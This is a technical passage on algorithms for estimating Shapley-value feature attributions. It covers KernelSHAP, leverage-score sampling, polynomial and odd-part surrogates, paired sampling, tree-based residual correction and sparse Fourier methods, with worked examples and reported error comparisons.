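With a budget of $m$ evaluations, KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to $w(|S|)$ and solves the constrained regression on only those coalitions. If the game is linear, this gives the exact Shapley values once the sampled coalitions determine all the coefficients, which takes at least $d-1$ coalitions.

For other games, the result depends on which coalitions one draws. In the three-feature game, sampling only {1} and {2} gives the amounts (4, 0, 5), while sampling only {1,2} and {1,3} gives (1, 5, 3). Whatever the sample, the regression recovers the linear part of the game exactly, so all of its error comes from the residuals. MSR's error also includes sampling noise from the linear part. For large samples, one can estimate the regression's error by replacing $v$ with the residuals and $K$ with zero in the MSR formula. In the example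 this gives about $31/m$, compared with $54/m$ for MSR. Adding 100 to the game does not affect the regression. Permutation sampling has a lower error here, $24/m$, so a linear surrogate does not always beat it.

The regression estimate can be slightly biased, because the same random sample determines both the matrix and the targets. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, removed the bias by replacing the sampled matrix with its exact value, which turns KernelSHAP into a form of MSR. In 250 runs of each version on one prediction from a census dataset, the original had almost no bias and much lower variance, so they recommend it. They also proposed paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement and made both versions much more accurate.

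KernelSHAP had no guarantee for a finite number of samples until Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) proved one in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*. In their bounds, the number of evaluations the regression estimator needs depends on the regression's residuals, while the number the unbiased estimator needs depends on the whole game.

### Leverage scores

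KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are convenient but not optimal, and they strongly favour very small and very large coalitions. With 100 features, about 19.5% of the draws have size 1 or 99, although only 200 such coalitions exist. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) replace these sampling probabilities with ones from regression theory and call the result LeverageSHAP.

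The leverage score of a data point in a least-squares fit is how much the fitted value at that point rises when its observed value rises by 1. A point with a high score carries information that few other points can replace. Sampling points in proportion to their scores is a standard way to shrink a regression that is too large to solve. However, computing the scores normally requires all the data points, which here means almost $2^d$ coalitions.

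Musco and Witter avoid this with a short calculation. With the total fixed, a coalition of size $s$ enters the regression as a vector of squared length $w(s)\,s(d-s)/d$. The matrix of the regression is $1/d$ times the identity, so the leverage score is $d$ times this squared length:

$$\ell_S=w(s)\,s\,(d-s)=\frac{1}{\binom ds}.$$

Each of the $\binom ds$ coalitions of size $s$ has leverage score $1/\binom ds$, so the scores for each size add up to 1. Sampling by leverage score therefore means choosing a size uniformly from 1 to $d-1$ and then a random coalition of that size. The Shapley value also gives each coalition size the same total weight. With 100 features, only about 2% of the sampled coalitions have size 1 or 99.

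LeverageSHAP also uses paired sampling and avoids repeating coalitions, so it returns the exact Shapley values once the budget covers all of them. Musco and Witter prove that with

$$m=O\Bigl(d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}\Bigr)$$

evaluations, the weighted squared error of the fit is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The term $d\log(d/\delta)$ is what it takes for the sampled regression to resemble the full one, and $d/(\varepsilon\delta)$ controls the error due to the residuals. For the Shapley values themselves, this implies

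$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2,\qquad\gamma=\frac{\sum_Sw(|S|)\bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_Sw(|S|)\bigl(\sum_{i\in S}(\phi_i-\bar\phi)\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average Shapley value and both sums run over all coalitions except the empty and full ones. The quantity $\gamma$ compares what the linear fit misses with how much the fit varies between features. It is 0 for a linear game and $31/28\approx1.1$ for the three-feature game. If all features have nearly the same Shapley value, $\gamma$ can be huge, but this only reflects the small denominator. The absolute error depends on the numerator alone.

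The theorem does not specify the constants. For large samples drawn independently and without pairing, the calculation that gave $31/m$ shows that the expected relative squared error $\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2/\|\phi\|^2$ is at most about $\gamma\,(d-1)/m$. Musco and Witter measured $\gamma$ on four datasets small enough to enumerate every coalition. The median over 100 predictions ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, and on each dataset at least three quarters of the predictions had a $\gamma$ below 1. The highest median was for the Adult census data, which had 12 features in this test. With $m=10d$, a $\gamma$ of 0.4 gives a relative squared error of up to 0.037. The measured median for LeverageSHAP without pairing was 0.027, which suggests that the formula is useful even for small budgets.

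They also constructed games with different values of $\gamma$. The errors of KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP both rose with $\gamma$, so the dependence is not just a weakness of the proof.

### How much LeverageSHAP gains

Musco and Witter's main experiments used eight datasets from the SHAP package and boosted ensembles of 100 trees of depth 4. TreeSHAP computed the true Shapley values. The table gives mean relative squared errors, in thousandths, over 100 runs with $m=10d$. It omits a dataset with four features, for which this budget covers every coalition.

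| Dataset (features) | KernelSHAP, unpaired | KernelSHAP, paired | KernelSHAP in the SHAP package | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP, repeats allowed | LeverageSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (8) | 30 | 0.69 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Diabetes (10) | 59 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Adult (12) | 60 | 6.4 | 10 | 13 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Correlated (60) | 47 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
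| Independent (60) | 27 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| NHANES (79) | 54 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Communities (101) | 118 | 26 | 23 | 29 | 14 | 14 |

LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP and permutation sampling on every dataset. Its squared error was on average 50% lower than that of the SHAP package's version of KernelSHAP, across budgets from $5d$ to $160d$. Since squared error falls in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the budget, doubling the budget would give about the same reduction. The average includes much larger reductions on the small datasets, where one could often evaluate every coalition. On the four datasets with 60 or more features, the reduction was between 25% and 51%.

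Several changes contribute to this gain. Paired KernelSHAP and the version of LeverageSHAP that allows repeats both use pairing and sample with replacement, so comparing them isolates the effect of leverage scores. Sampling by leverage scores alone reduced the error by 4% to 25% on the three small datasets and by 38% to 47% on the others. Pairing matters much more, since LeverageSHAP's errors were about 5 to 50 times as large without it. The package's version of KernelSHAP was also less accurate than the plain paired version on five of the seven datasets, so part of the gain reflects the package's implementation.

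All these games come from trees of depth 4, so they have no interactions among more than four features. Models with higher-order interactions could give different results. Chen, Seshadri and their co-authors also tested several sampling distributions on tree ensembles, including some for images, and found that none was best everywhere. In theory, KernelSHAP's probabilities are at most a logarithmic factor worse than leverage scores, and for some games they are much better. The researchers propose the geometric mean of the two distributions as a compromise. Its bounds are never worse than those for leverage scores, up to constant factors. It chooses size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$, the same distribution that Li and colleagues show to be optimal for MSR.

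### Any model and any value function

Sampling estimators work unchanged on neural networks, voting forests and the observational game, where exact computation is intractable in general, although the amount of computation per evaluation differs. The user can also stop sampling once the estimates seem accurate enough. Covert and Lee show how to use the samples already drawn to estimate the remaining uncertainty and predict how many more are needed to reach a chosen accuracy.

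Sampling more coalitions does not correct systematic errors in the values of $v$, such as those from a small, fixed set of background points. Random errors drawn independently for each evaluation average out, but they slow convergence. When Musco and Witter added such noise, LeverageSHAP remained more accurate than KernelSHAP at low and moderate noise levels, but the two had similar accuracy at the highest levels, where the noise dominated.

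The main drawback of sampling estimators is slow convergence. Their typical error falls as $1/\sqrt m$, so each additional correct digit takes 100 times as many evaluations. For a tree ensemble, TreeSHAP is faster and exact up to rounding. Where no exact algorithm exists and each evaluation takes a lot of compute, reducing the surrogate's residual is often more practical than enlarging the sample. The residual of a linear surrogate comes entirely from interactions between features.

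## Polynomial surrogates and paired sampling

A linear surrogate misses only interactions, so the natural next step is to add some. Fumagalli and colleagues' PolySHAP fits a polynomial to the sampled coalitions and returns the polynomial's Shapley values. The gain depends on the sampling scheme. With paired sampling, a linear surrogate already gets the full benefit of pairwise interactions without fitting them, so only a polynomial of order three or higher can do better.

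### Adding terms to the regression

Choose a collection $\mathcal I$ of feature sets, each with at least two members, and approximate the game by

$$\hat v(S)=v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{\substack{T\in\mathcal I\\T\subseteq S}}a_T.$$

PolySHAP chooses the coefficients as KernelSHAP does. It minimises the squared error with the same weights $w(|S|)$ and requires $\hat v$ to match $v$ on the full coalition. The surrogate is already a Möbius expansion, so its Shapley values follow by splitting each coefficient equally among the features in its term:

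$$\phi_i(\hat v)=a_i+\sum_{\substack{T\in\mathcal I\\T\ni i}}\frac{a_T}{|T|}.$$

If $\mathcal I$ is empty, this is KernelSHAP. For the three-feature game with Shapley values (6, 2, 1), fitting all the coalitions gives these coefficients:

| Terms in the surrogate | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_{12}$ | $a_{13}$ | $a_{23}$ | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 6 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – | 31 |
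| Single features and {1,2} | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 5 | – | – | 6 |
| Single features and all pairs | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every row gives the Shapley values (6, 2, 1). In the second row, feature 1 receives $3.5+5/2=6$ and feature 2 receives $-0.5+5/2=2$. The coefficients differ from those of the game. The pair {1,2} has a Möbius coefficient of 2 in the game but 5 in the second fit, where the larger value compensates for the missing terms.

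### Why the full-budget fit is exact

The agreement between the rows follows from a geometric argument. Each game is a point in a space with one coordinate per coalition, and the distance between two games is based on their weighted squared differences. The polynomials that use a given set of terms and match $v$ on the empty and full coalitions form a flat subset of this space. Least squares finds the point in this subset closest to $v$, which is the orthogonal projection of $v$ onto it. The linear surrogates form a smaller flat subset inside the first, like a line in a plane.

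Projecting a point onto a plane and then onto a line in that plane gives the same result as projecting it directly onto the line. Likewise, the game $v$ and its polynomial surrogate $\hat v$ have the same best linear approximation. By the theorem behind KernelSHAP, the coefficients of a game's best linear approximation are its Shapley values, so $v$ and $\hat v$ have the same Shapley values.

The argument works for any set of terms that includes all the single features, whatever the other terms are, but it depends on the weights. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) recall in *Faith-Shap* that a linear fit with equal weights on all coalitions gives Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values. The argument also requires the surrogates to form a flat set, which boosted trees do not.

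The extra terms do not change the attributions when every coalition is evaluated. They matter when the budget is limited, because the residuals then cause sampling error. For large samples drawn independently, the expected squared error can be calculated as it was for the linear surrogate, using the new residuals. It is $6/m$ with the pair {1,2} and $1.5/m$ with all three pairs, compared with $31/m$ for the linear surrogate and $24/m$ for permutation sampling.

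Large surrogates are less suited to small samples, because a budget only slightly above the number of terms leaves very little data for estimating each coefficient.

### The algorithm and its cost

PolySHAP starts by drawing $m$ coalitions. The ideal sampling probabilities would be the leverage scores of the larger regression, which have no known closed form beyond the linear case. Fumagalli and colleagues found that these scores differ little from the linear ones in practice, so they recommend LeverageSHAP's sampling rule. If the expected number of draws for some coalition size exceeds the number of coalitions of that size, the sampler evaluates all of them instead.

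The regression has one row per sampled coalition and one column per term. The entry for coalition $S$ and term $T$ is zero unless $S$ contains all of $T$. With $m$ coalitions and $d'$ terms, solving the regression takes on the order of $m\,d'^2+d'^3$ steps, and converting the coefficients into Shapley values takes $d\,d'$. A full cubic in 30 features has 4,525 terms, so with 20,000 evaluations the regression takes about $5\times10^{11}$ operations, compared with $2\times10^7$ for a linear surrogate. This is minor when each evaluation requires running a large neural network, but the regression can dominate the running time for small tree models, which produce an output almost instantly.

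The number of terms grows so fast that a budget is often large enough for all terms of one degree but not for all those of the next. With 101 features there are 5,050 pairs and 166,650 triples. PolySHAP can therefore use a partial set, with all terms up to some order and a selection from the next. Fumagalli and colleagues tried including half the terms of the highest order and, for problems with 60 or more features, $d\log\binom d3$ triples. With 60 features this is fewer than a thousand of the 34,220 possible triples. The projection argument also covers partial sets, so a poor selection cannot make the full-budget result wrong. But PolySHAP has no method for identifying which triples matter, and a selection made without information about the game will probably miss most of the important ones.

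### Earlier polynomial surrogates

Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) proposed a method of this kind before PolySHAP. In *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, they replaced KernelSHAP's linear function with a Choquet integral, a generalised weighted average that allows for interactions. To save evaluations, they assumed that the game is $k$-additive, meaning that it has degree at most $k$.

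Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, extended the approach to games of any origin. Their surrogate uses a different set of parameters, the Shapley interaction indices, which in terms of Möbius coefficients are

$$I(T)=\sum_{R\supseteq T}\frac{\alpha_R}{|R|-|T|+1}.$$

For a single feature, this is the Shapley value, so the fitted parameters include the attributions and no conversion is needed. They proved that fitting on every coalition with KernelSHAP's weights gives the exact Shapley values for $k$ up to 3, and conjectured the same for higher $k$. In the PolySHAP paper, Fumagalli and colleagues then proved it for every $k$. Their proof shows that a function's indices above order $k$ are all zero exactly when its Möbius coefficients above order $k$ are all zero, so the projection argument applies.

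The two methods can still disagree on a sample. The $k$-additive regression does not force the surrogate to match the game on the empty coalition, which leaves it with one more variable to estimate. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend PolySHAP for this reason, and because its regression matrix contains simple indicators instead of sums of Bernoulli numbers.

In tests on games with 9 to 14 features, Pelegrina and colleagues found that surrogates with $k=1$ or 2 converged slowly and that $k=3$ was usually the best compromise. To choose $k$ for a new game, they suggest fitting surrogates with increasing $k$ to the same sample and stopping when the fit no longer improves much. But a better fit to the game does not always give better Shapley values, and with paired sampling it can fail to improve them at all.

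Faith-SHAP, Tsai and colleagues' method, uses the same regression but reports the coefficients as interaction scores instead of splitting them among single features. Many interaction scores satisfy the natural extensions of the four Shapley axioms. Tsai and colleagues prove that among scores defined by a weighted polynomial fit, only the fit with KernelSHAP's weights and exact constraints satisfies all four. They also give a closed formula for how the fit absorbs terms above its degree. In a fit of degree 2, a three-feature term adds half its coefficient to each of its pairs and subtracts a sixth of it from each of its features. In the last row of the table above, the term on {1,2,3} has coefficient 3, so the pairs {1,3} and {2,3} have 1.5 although the game has no such pairwise terms.

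Conversion to Shapley values can hide individual contributions and interactions that cancel, as one of their examples shows. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.2 through friction, so the whole group produces $11-0.2\times55=0$ and everyone's Shapley value is 0. The degree-2 fit gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.19. Each person belongs to ten pairs and bears half of each pair's loss, which cancels the 0.95.

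### Odd and even games

Every game is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when one replaces a coalition $S$ by its complement $\bar S$, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}2,\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}2.$$

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. For example, suppose a game with two features is worth 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. This game is even because each coalition has the same value as its complement. Adding a feature first raises the value by 1, and adding it second lowers the value by 1, so both Shapley values are zero.

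The same cancellation happens in every even game. Suppose that in some order the features in $A$ arrive before feature $i$ and those in $B$ after it. Feature $i$ contributes $v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A)$ in this order and $v(B\cup\{i\})-v(B)$ in the reverse order. Because $A\cup\{i\}$ is the complement of $B$, and $A$ is the complement of $B\cup\{i\}$, the first contribution is minus the second in an even game. Since every order has a reverse, the average over all orders is zero.

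A consequence is that the Shapley formula needs only the differences between complementary coalitions:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\mu(|S|-1)\,\bigl[v(S)-v(\bar S)\bigr].$$

For feature 1 in the three-feature game, the differences are 4 for {1}, 6 for {1,2}, 4 for {1,3} and 9 for the full coalition. Multiplied by their Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, these differences add up to 6.

In the Fourier basis, $\chi_T(\bar S)=(-1)^{|T|}\chi_T(S)$, so each basis function is odd or even according to the parity of $|T|$. This is why only odd-order coefficients appear in the Fourier formula for the Shapley value. The Möbius indicators do not separate this way. For example, the indicator of {1,2} is 1 on {1,2} and 0 on its complement, so it has both an odd and an even part.

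### How pairing separates the regression

Covert and Lee proposed paired sampling but could analyse it only for their unbiased variant of KernelSHAP. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli and colleagues explain how paired sampling affects the regression itself.

Let $r=v-\hat v$ be the residual. A coalition and its complement have the same weight, because $w(s)=w(d-s)$, and their squared residuals satisfy

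$$r(S)^2+r(\bar S)^2=2\,r_{\text{odd}}(S)^2+2\,r_{\text{even}}(S)^2.$$

If the sample consists of complementary pairs, the total error is the sum of two terms, one involving only the odd part of the surrogate and the other only the even part. As long as the surrogate class allows the two parts to vary independently, the regression fits each part separately, and the Shapley values depend on the fitted odd part.

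A linear surrogate is a constant plus parity functions of order 1, so apart from the constant it is odd. Including all pairs of features adds parity functions of order 2, which are even and so leave the odd problem unchanged. Paired KernelSHAP and paired PolySHAP of degree 2 therefore return identical Shapley values for any game and any sample that determines both sets of coefficients. With 100 features, paired KernelSHAP needs 99 pairs, or 198 evaluations, to determine its coefficients, while paired PolySHAP of degree 2 needs at least 9,900 evaluations.

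Fumagalli and colleagues first proved this result in the PolySHAP paper by explicitly converting quadratic coefficients to linear ones, an approach that is hard to generalise. They had also noticed that paired surrogates of degrees 3 and 4 gave identical attributions, and conjectured that degrees $k$ and $k+1$ always agree when $k$ is odd. The odd-even split gives a short proof of this conjecture, because going from an odd degree $k$ to $k+1$ adds only parity functions of even order, which cannot affect the odd problem.

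Under paired sampling, raising the polynomial's degree from 1 to 2 can greatly improve the fit without changing any of the attributions, so fit alone is an unreliable guide to choosing the degree.

### Exact answers for games of degree 2

If the game has degree 2, the quadratic surrogate fits it perfectly, so paired KernelSHAP is exact. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, had already proved this special case. Any $d-1$ linearly independent coalitions and their complements are enough for exactness.

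Without the three-way term, the example has a total of 6 and Shapley values of (5, 1, 0). Paired sampling recovers these values from only {1}, {2}, and their complements {2,3} and {1,3}. The first pair, {1} and {2,3}, has values 4 and 0. A linear surrogate with amounts $x_1,x_2,x_3$ and total 6 predicts a difference of $x_1-x_2-x_3=2x_1-6$, so $x_1=5$. The second pair, {2} and {1,3}, has values 0 and 4, so $2x_2-6=-4$ and $x_2=1$. The total then gives $x_3=0$. With the three-way term restored, the same four coalitions give (6.5, 2.5, 0) instead of the exact Shapley values (6, 2, 1).

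Mayer and Wüthrich suggest using this to test whether a game has degree 2, concluding that it does if every choice of $d-1$ independent coalitions leads to the same attributions. The odd-even split shows that this conclusion is too strong. A parity function on four features has degree 4, but it is even, so all its complementary differences are zero and it passes the test. The test detects whether the odd part of the game is linear, apart from a constant, which is more useful to know when computing Shapley values.

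Permutation sampling also has a paired version, which uses each random order together with its reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single order and its reverse give exact Shapley values for a game of degree 2. This version has an advantage over KernelSHAP when the game is a sum of separate games on disjoint groups of features. Any order then gives each group its correct total, and an order and its reverse give exact Shapley values for the members of any group with only pairwise interactions, however complicated the other groups are. In an example with five features, two of which formed such a group, one order and its reverse gave feature 1 its exact value of −0.8153, while paired KernelSHAP gave −0.8593 after 100 random pairs. The permutation estimates for the other three features were poor, as one would expect from a single order and its reverse.

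Neither paired permutation sampling nor paired KernelSHAP is better in every case. For an exponential game with ten features, paired permutation sampling had the smaller error for a given number of samples, but each of its samples takes about ten times as many evaluations. After Mayer and Wüthrich adjusted for this, paired KernelSHAP had the smaller error.

### When pairing helps

At a fixed budget of $m$ evaluations, pairing reduces the number of independent choices of coalition from $m$ to $m/2$. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the large-sample variance of KernelSHAP, but they compare $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, so the paired version uses twice as many evaluations. Covert and Lee compare equal numbers of evaluations for the unbiased variant, where pairing is guaranteed to help only if the game satisfies a condition on its covariances.

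The calculation behind the $31/m$ figure makes the trade-off explicit for large samples. Without pairing, the odd and even parts of the residual both contribute to the error. Pairing removes the contribution of the even part and doubles that of the odd part. If the two contributions are $O/m$ and $E/m$, the error is

$$\frac{O+E}m\ \text{ without pairing},\qquad\frac{2\,O}m\ \text{ with pairing},$$

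so pairing helps when $E$ is larger than $O$. For the linear surrogate in the three-feature game, $O=1.5$ and $E=29.5$, and pairing reduces the error from $31/m$ to $3/m$. For the surrogate with all pairs, the residual is entirely odd, and pairing raises the error from $1.5/m$ to $3/m$.

This explains why pairing reduces KernelSHAP's error so much. The even part of a linear surrogate's residual contains all the interactions of order 2, which are probably the strongest in most models. A five-fold reduction in error, the smallest that Musco and Witter observed for LeverageSHAP, corresponds to an even part with nine times the weight of the odd part. A surrogate that already includes the order-2 interactions has much less to gain from pairing, and in the PolySHAP experiments pairing improved the quadratic surrogate only marginally.

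### OddSHAP

If only the odd part matters, a surrogate should not include terms for the even part. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP algorithm therefore fits only a constant and parity functions of odd order. With 101 features there are still 166,650 triples, so OddSHAP also selects which interactions to include.

It first evaluates $m$ coalitions in complementary pairs and fits boosted trees to the results. It then uses an existing method, ProxySPEX, to read the trees' Fourier coefficients, and keeps the odd-order interactions with the largest coefficients. It keeps $\lceil m/10\rceil-d$ interactions, so that with the $d$ single features included there are about ten evaluations per term. With 101 features and 11,126 evaluations, this allows 1,012 interactions. These can be of any odd order that the trees can express, whereas a polynomial of degree 3 includes interactions among at most three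 features.

The trees serve only to choose the terms. OddSHAP then estimates the coefficients $\beta_T$ afresh by regressing the half-differences $v_{\text{odd}}(S)$ on the selected parity functions, with KernelSHAP's weights and the constraint

$$\sum_T\beta_T=-\frac{v([d])-v(\emptyset)}2,$$

which makes the attributions add up to the right total. Each pair supplies one half-difference, so the regression has only $m/2$ rows. The Fourier formula then converts the coefficients into Shapley values.

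The projection argument also holds in the Fourier basis, because the constant and the first-order parity functions span the same functions as the linear surrogates. OddSHAP is therefore a consistent estimator even if the trees select useless interactions, since a bad selection only makes the residual larger.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested these design choices on eight games with 14 to 101 features. With 10,000 evaluations, paired sampling was more accurate than unpaired sampling on all eight. The worst combination was unpaired sampling with only odd terms, presumably because the even part of the game then acts as noise that the regression can neither fit nor cancel. Under paired sampling, allowing even terms made the results slightly worse because they took the place of odd terms. Allowing two evaluations per term instead of ten led to overfitting. The tree settings made little difference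 as long as the maximum depth was at least 5.

In 2025, Zhou, Mee, Hamers and Zheng published a competing method that also relies on the odd part of the game but makes a stronger assumption, that all interactions of order 5 or higher are zero. It evaluates a fixed design of about $d^2$ coalitions. Fumagalli and colleagues found it more accurate than OddSHAP on several tree models, where such interactions are negligible, and much less accurate on an image model and a language model, where they are not negligible.

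OddSHAP has several limitations, most of which its paper acknowledges. The number of terms grows with the budget, so the regression time grows with the cube of $m$, and doubling the budget makes this step take eight times as long. The researchers recommend capping the number of terms when the budget is large. Pairing also halves the number of independent observations, which increases the variance and makes different interactions harder to tell apart. The researchers do not guarantee that paired sampling will outperform unpaired sampling on a particular game. OddSHAP also discards any information the even interactions might carry about the odd ones, although earlier work found the two to be correlated. With fewer than $10d$ evaluations, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the boosted trees, which do not have the full-budget guarantee.

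## Tree, Fourier and Gaussian-process surrogates

OddSHAP uses boosted trees only as a fallback, while Witter and colleagues' RegressionMSR estimator uses them at every budget. A polynomial has a coefficient for every term it allows, but a tree includes an interaction only where doing so improves the fit. Sparse Fourier expansions, tensor networks and Gaussian processes avoid a fixed list of terms in other ways. Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for all these surrogates, but some surrogates can give wrong values even after every coalition has been evaluated.

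### Boosted trees

The training data for the trees are $m$ rows of $d$ zeros and ones, one row per sampled coalition, with $v(S)$ as the target. Any boosted-tree library can fit the trees. Each leaf corresponds to a condition such as "features 1 and 4 are present and feature 7 is absent". Interventional TreeSHAP then computes the trees' Shapley values, with the all-ones vector as the input and the all-zeros vector as the only background point. This takes $O(TL)$ time for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, which is negligible if evaluating $v$ means running a large neural network.

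Suppose we fit one tree to the three-feature game with Shapley values (6, 2, 1), using every coalition except the full one. The tree tests whether feature 1 is present and, if so, whether feature 2 is. It predicts 0 without feature 1, 4 with feature 1 but not feature 2, and 6 with both, which matches the game on all seven coalitions. The leaf with value 4 contributes 2 to feature 1 and $-2$ to feature 2, and the leaf with value 6 contributes 3 to each. The tree's Shapley values are therefore (5, 1, 0), which differ from the game's because the tree equals the game without its triple term.

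### Exact values of the wrong function

Adding the missing coalition to the training data does not solve the problem. A least-squares tree of depth 2 then predicts 7.5, the average of 6 and 9, when features 1 and 2 are both present, and its Shapley values are (5.75, 1.75, 0). Boosting with enough trees of depth 2 would fit every pairwise interaction and give (5.75, 1.75, 0.75), but no number of such trees can represent the triple term. TreeSHAP makes no error in any of these cases. The error comes from misspecification, meaning that the surrogate class does not contain the game.

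A quadratic PolySHAP surrogate also lacks the triple term, but it gives exact Shapley values when fitted to all coalitions, because its weights and constraints make the fit a projection that preserves those values. Boosted trees don't guarantee this. They usually minimise a different loss, and depth limits, shrinkage and early stopping keep them from reaching even that loss's minimum. Trees of depth 3 could fit this small game perfectly, but with 100 features the trees may not be deep enough.

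### Residual correction

Shapley values are linear, so those of $v$ are the sum of the Shapley values of the surrogate $\hat v$ and the residual $v-\hat v$. The first tree's residual is 3 on the full coalition and 0 elsewhere, so it contributes 1 to each feature's Shapley value. The second tree's residual is $-1.5$ on {1,2} and $1.5$ on the full coalition.

| Tree | Tree's Shapley values | Residual's Shapley values | Sum |
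|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted without the full coalition | (5, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (6, 2, 1) |
| Fitted to all eight coalitions | (5.75, 1.75, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 1) | (6, 2, 1) |

In a large game, the residual's Shapley values are as hard to compute as those of the game itself. RegressionMSR therefore estimates them by maximum sample reuse:

$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(\hat v)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{c_i(S_j)}{P(S_j)}\bigl[v(S_j)-\hat v(S_j)\bigr].$$

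MSR has the drawback that its variance depends on the squared values of the game. The variance of RegressionMSR's correction depends instead on the squared residuals, which are small if the trees fit well. For the second tree, the expected squared error of the correction from fresh samples is about $1.9/m$, compared with $54/m$ when MSR estimates the Shapley values directly. If the sample includes every coalition, the correction is exact for any surrogate, so RegressionMSR is a consistent estimator.

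For the tree surrogates, Witter and colleagues sample coalition sizes $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$, the optimal distribution for MSR. This distribution also suits the fitting step because it makes the trees' ordinary squared loss proportional, on average, to the bound on the error of the correction.

### Separate samples for fitting and correcting

The version of RegressionMSR that takes the least computation fits the trees to all $m$ coalitions and computes the correction from the same coalitions. Trees can fit their training data closely, which makes the residuals on those data too small and the correction too weak. For example, the first tree's residual is zero on all seven training coalitions, so the correction is also zero and the estimate stays at (5, 1, 0).

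With a linear surrogate and KernelSHAP's weights, the correction on the training data is zero, because the least-squares fit already balances the residuals between the features for any sample. Witter and colleagues conclude that the linear version without separate samples is exactly LeverageSHAP.

Their remedy for trees is cross-fitting. They divide the sample into ten parts, fit ten ensembles that each leave out one part, correct each ensemble on the part it has not seen, and average the ten results, which makes the estimates unbiased. If the sampler never repeats a coalition, one more adjustment is necessary. The trees have not seen the held-out coalitions, so the residuals of these coalitions tend to be larger than average and cannot represent all coalitions. The algorithm therefore counts the known residuals of the training coalitions exactly and uses the held-out residuals to represent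 only the coalitions outside the training set. In the example, this adds a residual of 3 only for the full coalition and gives the correct (1, 1, 1).

With $40d$ evaluations, cross-fitting reduced the mean relative error of the Shapley values from $2.95\times10^{-4}$ to $1.67\times10^{-4}$ on datasets with fewer than 30 features, and from $2.20\times10^{-4}$ to $1.03\times10^{-4}$ on datasets with more features. Cross-fitting took 5 to 8 times as long because it trains ten ensembles instead of one. Witter and colleagues recommend skipping cross-fitting only when running time matters most.

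They also prove an error bound for cross-fitting with $k$ parts. With $m\ge k^2d/(\varepsilon\delta)$ independent samples, the squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ times a weighted sum of the squared residuals, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With ten parts, $k^2=100$, so the bound is far too pessimistic for choosing a budget. It is more useful for showing that the quality of the worst of the ten fits controls the error. The bound does not cover how many evaluations the trees need to fit well.

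### Sparse Fourier expansions

The Fourier formula turns a surrogate's Fourier coefficients directly into Shapley attributions, so a surrogate with few nonzero coefficients needs no dedicated Shapley algorithm. The difficult part is finding the right coefficients among the $2^d$ possible ones.

In *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024) compute a Fourier expansion of the model itself rather than of the game for one prediction. Their method, FourierSHAP, requires binary inputs, so it divides continuous features into ranges and encodes each category as a separate bit. For an ensemble of $T$ trees of depth $D$, the expansion is exact and has $O(T\cdot4^D)$ terms. For a neural network, a sparse Fourier algorithm finds an approximation, which they expect to be accurate because such networks tend to learn functions with mostly low-order terms.

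The explanation of an input $x$ can be computed separately for each background point $z$ and each parity function in the expansion. For a parity function on a set $T$, features on which $x$ and $z$ agree have no effect, so only the subset $T'$ of $T$ on which they differ matters. The game is, up to sign, a parity function on $T'$, so the Fourier formula gives its Shapley values. Summing over $K$ terms and $n$ background points takes on the order of $dnK$ operations. The expansion has to be computed only once, and explaining each input then takes little computation and no further calls to the model. However, the expansion has to approximate the model across all inputs, whereas most surrogates only have to describe how one prediction changes when features are absent.

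SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, works on the game for a single prediction. It evaluates coalitions in structured patterns so that the Fourier coefficients add up in groups. Shifting a pattern flips the signs of some coefficients, and when one large coefficient dominates a group, its pattern of signs identifies the features it involves. Kang and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm of this type that, in its original form, failed on all their problems. With 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 evaluations to find interactions of up to five features, out of about 79 million possible ones.

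*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth of the twenty thousand large language model runs otherwise used for one explanation, because it also exploits a hierarchy among interactions. Large interactions usually come with large interactions among their subsets. Butler and colleagues found this by applying SPEX to a sentiment classifier and an image-captioning task until it explained more than 90% of the variance. They then took the interactions with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. Boosted trees are good at learning such hierarchies.

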